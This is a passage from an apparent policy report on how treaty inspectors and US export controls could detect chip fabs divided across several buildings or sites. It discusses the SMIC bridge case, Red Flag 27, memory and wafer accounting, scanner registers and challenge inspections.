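The chances of discovery aren't independent if the sites share a cover story. Suppose p is equally likely to be 0.02 at every site, because the story works, or 0.26 at every site, because it doesn't. The average is still 0.14, but the chance of finding at least one site falls from 60 percent to 48 percent. If inspectors find one site, however, they are more likely to find others.

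The Amad archive was an extreme case of shared exposure, because one set of documents revealed nine previously unknown sites. Investigators already knew about some of the sites, but that had not led them to all the others. A fab that did its lithography at a separate site would be easier to trace, because a truck would leave for the other site every 72 minutes on average, and anyone watching the gate could follow it. If the only split were between making the transistors and adding the wiring, the watcher might have to wait three days for a truck.

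Finding a site also does not prove a violation, since a partial site might have a lawful purpose. Learning what a site was for can take years. Western intelligence publicly revealed Fordow in Iran as a secret nuclear facility in 2009, according to the BBC's *Damaged or destroyed*, but its origin in the Amad programme became clear only from the archive nine years later.

Suppose a partial site proves a violation on its own one time in three. The chance of finding at least one of six sites is F = 1 − (1 − p)⁶, and the chance of finding at least one that is proof by itself is D = 1 − (1 − p/3)⁶. If inspectors can turn a share r of their inconclusive discoveries into proof by tracing the other sites, then

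chance of proof = D + r × (F − D).

The table gives the value of p below which six sites are safer for the owner than one complete fab that inspectors would find, and recognise, with probability 0.6:

| Share of inconclusive discoveries that lead to proof | Dispersal helps the owner if p is below |
|---|---|
| None | 0.42 |
| Half | 0.24 |
| All | 0.14 |

If inspectors can't investigate leads, dispersal helps the owner even when each site is fairly easy to find. The right to investigate therefore matters as much as better satellites. Baker found no known major failures in the strongest system of nuclear inspections, which makes it much easier for inspectors to visit undeclared sites. However, undiscovered failures would not appear in that record.

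The owner also can't easily reduce both the traffic and the evidence at each site. Separating lithography from the other steps makes each building harder to recognise, but trucks then travel between the buildings every day. Splitting production once, after the transistors are made and before the wiring is added, requires very few trucks but leaves a recognisable fab at both sites.

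## How rules can treat several buildings as one fab

An owner can also divide a fab on paper without hiding anything. If a rule restricts an advanced fab but not the older one next door, the owner benefits from keeping the two legally separate. Something like this seems to have happened in China, and the American response is the closest thing so far to a rule on divided fabs.

### The bridge between two SMIC buildings

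*Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024), an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describes two SMIC fabs joined by a bridge. An automated overhead track can carry wafers across it, so for production the two buildings form one continuous cleanroom, but US law treated them as separate. One worked on advanced logic for AI chips and was on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a US licence to receive American goods. The other ran older processes and could still import machines that suit both old and advanced chips.

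The article also covers plants linked to Huawei. Pengjin High-Tech, a gallium nitride semiconductor start-up, was building a cleanroom across the street from PXW, an advanced logic chipmaker that was on the Entity List. Pensun had a new plant in Shenzhen next to one of SMIC's. Neither Pengjin nor Pensun was on the list. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei's network of fabs would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment in 2024, which would make it the fourth-largest buyer in the world.

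Patel and colleagues documented the buildings, the bridge and each company's legal status, using satellite images of the plants and a partial family tree of Huawei's companies. They inferred what moved between the buildings. They don't report that anyone saw a restricted wafer cross the bridge, but ask whether readers believe that SMIC shares nothing over it.

The bridge is good evidence that SMIC wanted to move wafers between the buildings, since an automated track has little other use. But the bridge doesn't show which wafers moved, and chipmakers also link neighbouring fabs for ordinary reasons, such as using each other's spare machines. The evidence that wafers moved between buildings is weaker for the Huawei-linked plants, which had a street between them and no reported track. Common ownership makes it easy for the plants to share machines and gives their owner a reason to do so, but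 it doesn't prove that they did. The article includes no response from SMIC or Huawei.

None of this was hidden, and Patel and colleagues say they found the pattern very quickly with some satellite photos. The bridge also avoids nearly all the drawbacks of dispersal, because the wafers stay in clean carriers on an automatic track and arrive within minutes. The case therefore provides almost no evidence about whether a fab could work across sites hours apart, but it does show that an owner can benefit from the way a rule defines a factory.

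### Red Flag 27

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, addressed connected buildings in its December 2024 rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*. The Bureau normally considers each building a separate facility. The new rule added eight "red flags", or warning signs for sellers. The last, Red Flag 27, covers a customer whose building has a bridge, tunnel or other connection to a building that makes advanced chips.

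The Bureau of Industry and Security's guidance, *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, requires sellers to investigate any red flag they see. If they see none, they can generally rely on what the customer says. A seller who can't explain a red flag and ships anyway risks being treated as having known about a violation. An advisory opinion from the Bureau confirming that the customer's building doesn't make advanced chips resolves Red Flag 27. Without one, that building and the advanced fab count as a single facility, and the restrictions on the fab apply to both.

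Red Flag 27 fits the SMIC bridge exactly, and it puts the burden of proof on the people who want the sale. But it requires a physical connection, so two buildings on opposite sides of a street remain separate unless something joins them. A lithography site two hours' drive from its etch site would not raise the red flag, even if trucks carried every wafer between them 120 times.

Some of the other red flags concern a customer's ties and orders rather than its buildings. One applies when a new customer's managers or leading engineers overlap with those of a company on the Entity List. Another applies when a new customer asks for service on a machine that the supplier built for a company now on the list. A third applies when a fab for older chips orders equipment it wouldn't need at its level of technology. These red flags could catch a partial site that buys from American suppliers, if the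 suppliers notice them, but they don't cover machines that a state builds itself.

### Whether the rule still stands

Red Flag 27 probably still applies in late 2026. It was in the Bureau's guidance after the amendments of late 2025, and Congress has since been debating tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Its legal weight is less clear. The Bureau says in its introduction that the guidance "does not change or interpret" the regulations, yet it uses Red Flag 27 to tell sellers how to count buildings when they apply for licences.

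No public enforcement case seems to have depended on Red Flag 27. The largest recent penalty for exporting chipmaking equipment is described in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS for Illegally Exporting* (2026). Those shipments went to China between November 2020 and July 2022, according to Applied Materials (2026), well before Red Flag 27 existed. The company attributed them to a misunderstanding of how the regulations applied. The lack of cases doesn't show that the rule has failed, since sellers may have turned down orders without telling anyone.

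The government has more often acted against named companies. Reuters' *US tech clampdown widens to 32 firms across Asia and Middle East* (2025) reports that the government added two Chinese firms to the Entity List for acquiring American chipmaking equipment for SMIC. In April 2026 the Commerce Department sent letters to Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA about sales to Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker. The think tank FDD (2026) describes such letters as a quick way to halt sales to a particular customer.

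Rules that name companies can be evaded, because an owner can set up new ones. Patel and colleagues argue that shell companies appear faster than the government updates its rules, and that a buyer can have a machine delivered to a warehouse and then move it to any fab. McGuire also thinks lists can't keep up with China's building programme and complicated corporate structures. He wants to restrict all equipment capable of advanced production, whichever Chinese company is buying it.

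A bill before Congress, the MATCH Act, combines both approaches. According to a summary from the Office of Senator Pete Ricketts (2026), it would ban selling or servicing the most essential machines anywhere in a country of concern, except at plants that American or allied companies control. It would also cover every chipmaking facility of five Chinese companies, including SMIC and Huawei, and their subsidiaries and affiliates. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* reports that lawmakers want to stop these companies from buying equipment for older fabs and moving it to advanced ones. The company-wide rule would cover sites joined only by a road, if investigators could trace who owned them. The bill had not become law by early December 2026, and IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports that it may have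 to wait until 2027.

### Counting memory out and back

The December 2024 rule also contains a small example of accounting between sites. It restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China and some other countries, but let American and allied companies send some of it to packaging plants there without a licence. If the plant doesn't belong to an American or allied company, it has to send the packaged chips back to the exporter. The exporter then counts the memory units inside them and compares the total with the number it sent:

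mismatch = (units sent − units returned) / units sent.

A mismatch above 1 percent is a red flag. The exporter has to resolve it before passing the chips on to their designer, or sending more memory to the same designer or packaging plant. If the exporter can't, it has 60 days from finding the mismatch to report the quantities, the companies involved and what it has done to explain the difference. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected about ten reports a year, each taking 20 minutes.

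Suppose an exporter sends 100,000 stacks of memory and 98,500 come back inside packaged chips. The mismatch is 1.5 percent, so the exporter has to explain it. The packaging plant may have ruined 1,500 stacks, in which case it should be able to show the broken ones. If 99,100 stacks had come back, the mismatch would have been 0.9 percent and the exporter could have carried on without explaining it. The missing 900 stacks would still be enough for 180 processors with five stacks each.

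That loss is tolerable if it happens once. The small secret plant in the earlier example would need about 485,000 stacks a year. To lose that many without any shipment coming up more than 1 percent short, exporters would have to ship at least 48.5 million. So even a loose tolerance makes this a slow way to supply a secret plant. Adding up the mismatches over a year would make it slower still, because honest errors should partly cancel out while thefts add up.

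The rule doesn't track AI processors, because the packaging plant only has to send back chips that fall below the performance limits that define a restricted AI chip. It also relies on the exporter's own count, and an exporter that helped to divert memory could report a perfect match. A treaty would need inspectors to repeat some of the counts.

### Declaring every site that does part of the work

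An annex to Scher and colleagues' draft treaty is to define a chip production facility. If it described a complete fab, a state might not have to declare a site that carries out only some of the production steps. An inspector who found such a site would then have to prove what it was for.

A definition based on individual steps would close this gap. Each state could declare every site that patterns, etches, coats, plates, polishes or bonds 300 mm wafers, or packages them with high-bandwidth memory. Each declaration would also name the sites the wafers came from and went to next. Splitting the work between distant buildings or separate owners would then make no difference. A note to one section of the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule provides some precedent, because it defines chip production to include assembly, testing and packaging as well as work on the wafer.

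The steps should be ones that an inspector can recognise on the spot. It is easier to get around definitions based on how advanced a chip is. According to Patel and colleagues, memory chips from the Chinese company CXMT fell under the American controls of 2022, which applied to memory with an 18 nm "half-pitch", a measure of how closely its lines are packed. In 2023, a new way of calculating half-pitch put the same chips outside the controls, and CXMT renamed its process "19 nm". The Bureau later replaced half-pitch with the area of a memory cell and the amount of memory per square millimetre. Even a good measure of this kind is hard to apply at a polishing site, which has no finished chips to measure.

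A rule based on process steps would cover far more lawful sites than the few that make cutting-edge AI chips. Probably a few hundred sites process 300 mm wafers in some way, including laboratories and equipment makers' test lines. Exempting sites that handle fewer than, say, 50 different wafers a month would spare many of the laboratories. An owner who split a fab by process step couldn't use this exemption, because every wafer would still have to pass through every site. If the fab started 500 wafers a month, its etch building would handle about 500 different wafers a month. The owner could instead run a dozen tiny lines in parallel, but each would need its own scanner.

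The declarations would expose relatively little, mainly where sites are, roughly how much they produce and which companies work together. Customers and suppliers know much of this already, though a firm might object to revealing a new partnership.

A government hiding a fab would not declare its sites, but a declaration rule would still help when someone found one, because any undeclared site that processes wafers would be a violation, whatever it was making. In the earlier example of six partial sites, this would in effect turn every inconclusive discovery into proof. Dispersal would then help the owner only if each site had less than a 14 percent chance of discovery, compared with 42 percent, the threshold without the rule. Inspectors would still have to find a site and get inside it.

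### Counting part-finished wafers

For each declared site, inspectors could check the equation

missing wafers = opening stock + received − shipped − scrapped − closing stock.

The result should be zero. Wafers are easier to account for than nuclear material, which inspectors have to weigh and sample, because each wafer is a separate object that chipmakers normally engrave with its own identification code. American export law already treats unfinished wafers as goods, since one of its rules on foreign-made items applies to any wafer "whether finished or unfinished".

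The 1 percent tolerance for memory would be much too loose here. At the reference plant, 1 percent of a month's wafers is 100. With 60 large chips per wafer and a 70 percent yield, those wafers would produce 4,200 working processors a month, or about 50,000 a year.

A percentage tolerance is even less suitable when wafers return to the same step many times. If all the lithography were on a separate site, each of the reference plant's 10,000 wafers a month would go there 60 times, making 600,000 arrivals. If inspectors allowed 1 percent of arrivals to go missing, 6,000 wafers could disappear in a month, more than half of the plant's production. A tolerance works for memory because each unit goes out and back only once. For wafers that travel repeatedly, inspectors would have to track each wafer by its code and investigate every one that failed to arrive.

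Lawful fabs could mostly comply using records they already keep, since their software tracks every lot from machine to machine. They would also need to let inspectors check those records against randomly chosen wafers. Very few companies regularly move unfinished wafers between distant sites, as SK hynix reportedly does for EUV. A rule requiring companies to declare each such route would therefore affect almost nobody, and it would make any undeclared route a violation.

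The commercial secrets here are more sensitive. Counts of wafers started and scrapped reveal how much a fab produces and how often its process fails, and test results would reveal its yield. Companies would probably insist that inspectors see the detailed records on site and report only whether those records balance.

Scrap is the weak point, because a fab could write off good wafers as broken. If a fab processes 10,000 wafers a month and reports 2 percent as scrap, inspectors have only its word for what happened to those 200 wafers. They could require the fab to keep the pieces until someone had checked their codes and watched the pieces being crushed.

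A larger problem is that wafer accounts cover only recorded wafers. A secret chain of sites could start with its own blank wafers and never use a declared fab. Counting blanks at the companies that make them would help detect a large plant, but a plant that used 500 a month would need only 6,000 a year. The world's chipmakers use roughly 100 million 300 mm wafers a year, so 6,000 missing blanks would be indistinguishable from ordinary errors.

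### Following the scanners

An owner can't divide a scanner, so a register of these machines would be harder to avoid. It would list each machine's serial number, location and owner, and the owner would have to report any sale, move or scrapping. Inspectors would visit some of the machines every year.

The American rule has a modest version of this for some equipment that companies ship to certain fabs without a licence. The exporter must report each installation within 30 days and confirm every year that the machine isn't making advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected 306 installation reports a year, at five minutes each, or about 26 hours of work. A real register would cost more because of the visits, but the paperwork would be a small burden for an industry that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on one scanner. Patel and colleagues argue for repeating such checks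 regularly, because an owner can easily change how a machine is used after the first check.

Inspectors should also compare the number of exposures with the number of wafers, in case a declared fab does the lithography for an undeclared partner. The partner would then need no scanners of its own. Patel and colleagues suspect a similar arrangement, over a shorter distance, at the SMIC bridge. If the declared fab were the size of the reference plant, a partner making 500 wafers a month with the same process would add 30,000 exposures to the expected 600,000, or 5 percent. Fabs also expose test wafers and repeat failed exposures, so a 5 percent excess would be suspicious but not conclusive. Inspectors would need a record of each repeated exposure and the code of the wafer involved.

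The machines could supply some of this information. Patel and colleagues note that advanced chipmaking equipment sends operating data to its manufacturer, though Chinese law prevents American companies from sharing data from China with others. A treaty would have to override such laws. Chipmakers would also resist, because a full exposure record shows how many layers a process has and how often its engineers make mistakes. A sealed counter that recorded only the number of exposures and the wafer codes would reveal less.

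The register could miss the same scanners as tracing through ASML's sales, namely older ones and any that a state builds itself. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor the scanner factories too, including Shanghai Aishengna's. The register would also not cover buildings used only for etching or polishing.

### Inspecting a suspect site on request

The three measures so far mostly check what states declare. For undeclared sites, inspectors need the right to enter a building even when the host says they have no reason to inspect it. Baker's challenge inspections would give them that right, but for a divided fab it should also cover the other buildings that handle the wafers. If inspectors find half-made wafers, they should be able to ask where the wafers came from and where they were going, and visit those places before the owner can empty them.

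The notice period matters because some evidence is much easier to move than the rest. A plant that starts 500 wafers a month and takes 105 days to finish them has about 1,750 unfinished wafers, or 70 lots, which would fit in two trucks. Scanners, gas lines and vacuum pumps can't be moved overnight. Inspectors who arrive a few days after giving notice might find no wafers, so they should expect to rely on the machines as evidence, and the treaty should make undeclared wafer-processing machines a violation even if inspectors find no wafers.

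A false alarm disrupts a lawful company's work for a day or two and may expose secrets valuable to competitors, such as the layout of a production line, the settings on a machine's screen or the pattern on a wafer. The host could cover the screens and limit inspectors to counting machines, measuring the diameter of wafers and reading the wafers' codes. These checks would be enough to recognise an undeclared lithography or etch site. To judge whether its chips were advanced, inspectors would need to examine a few wafers more closely, perhaps with an instrument that reports only whether the features are smaller than an agreed size.

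The number of inspections would also be limited. At ten a year in one country, inspectors would need a decade to visit the roughly 100 flagged factories in the earlier example. If traffic data reduced the list to about seven suspicious pairs of buildings, they could visit one building in each pair within a year.

A host can still delay inspectors, or claim that a site is military and too sensitive to open. The treaty could count a refusal as a violation, but the other members would have to be willing to act on it without seeing inside. Inspectors would also never visit a site that nobody suspects.
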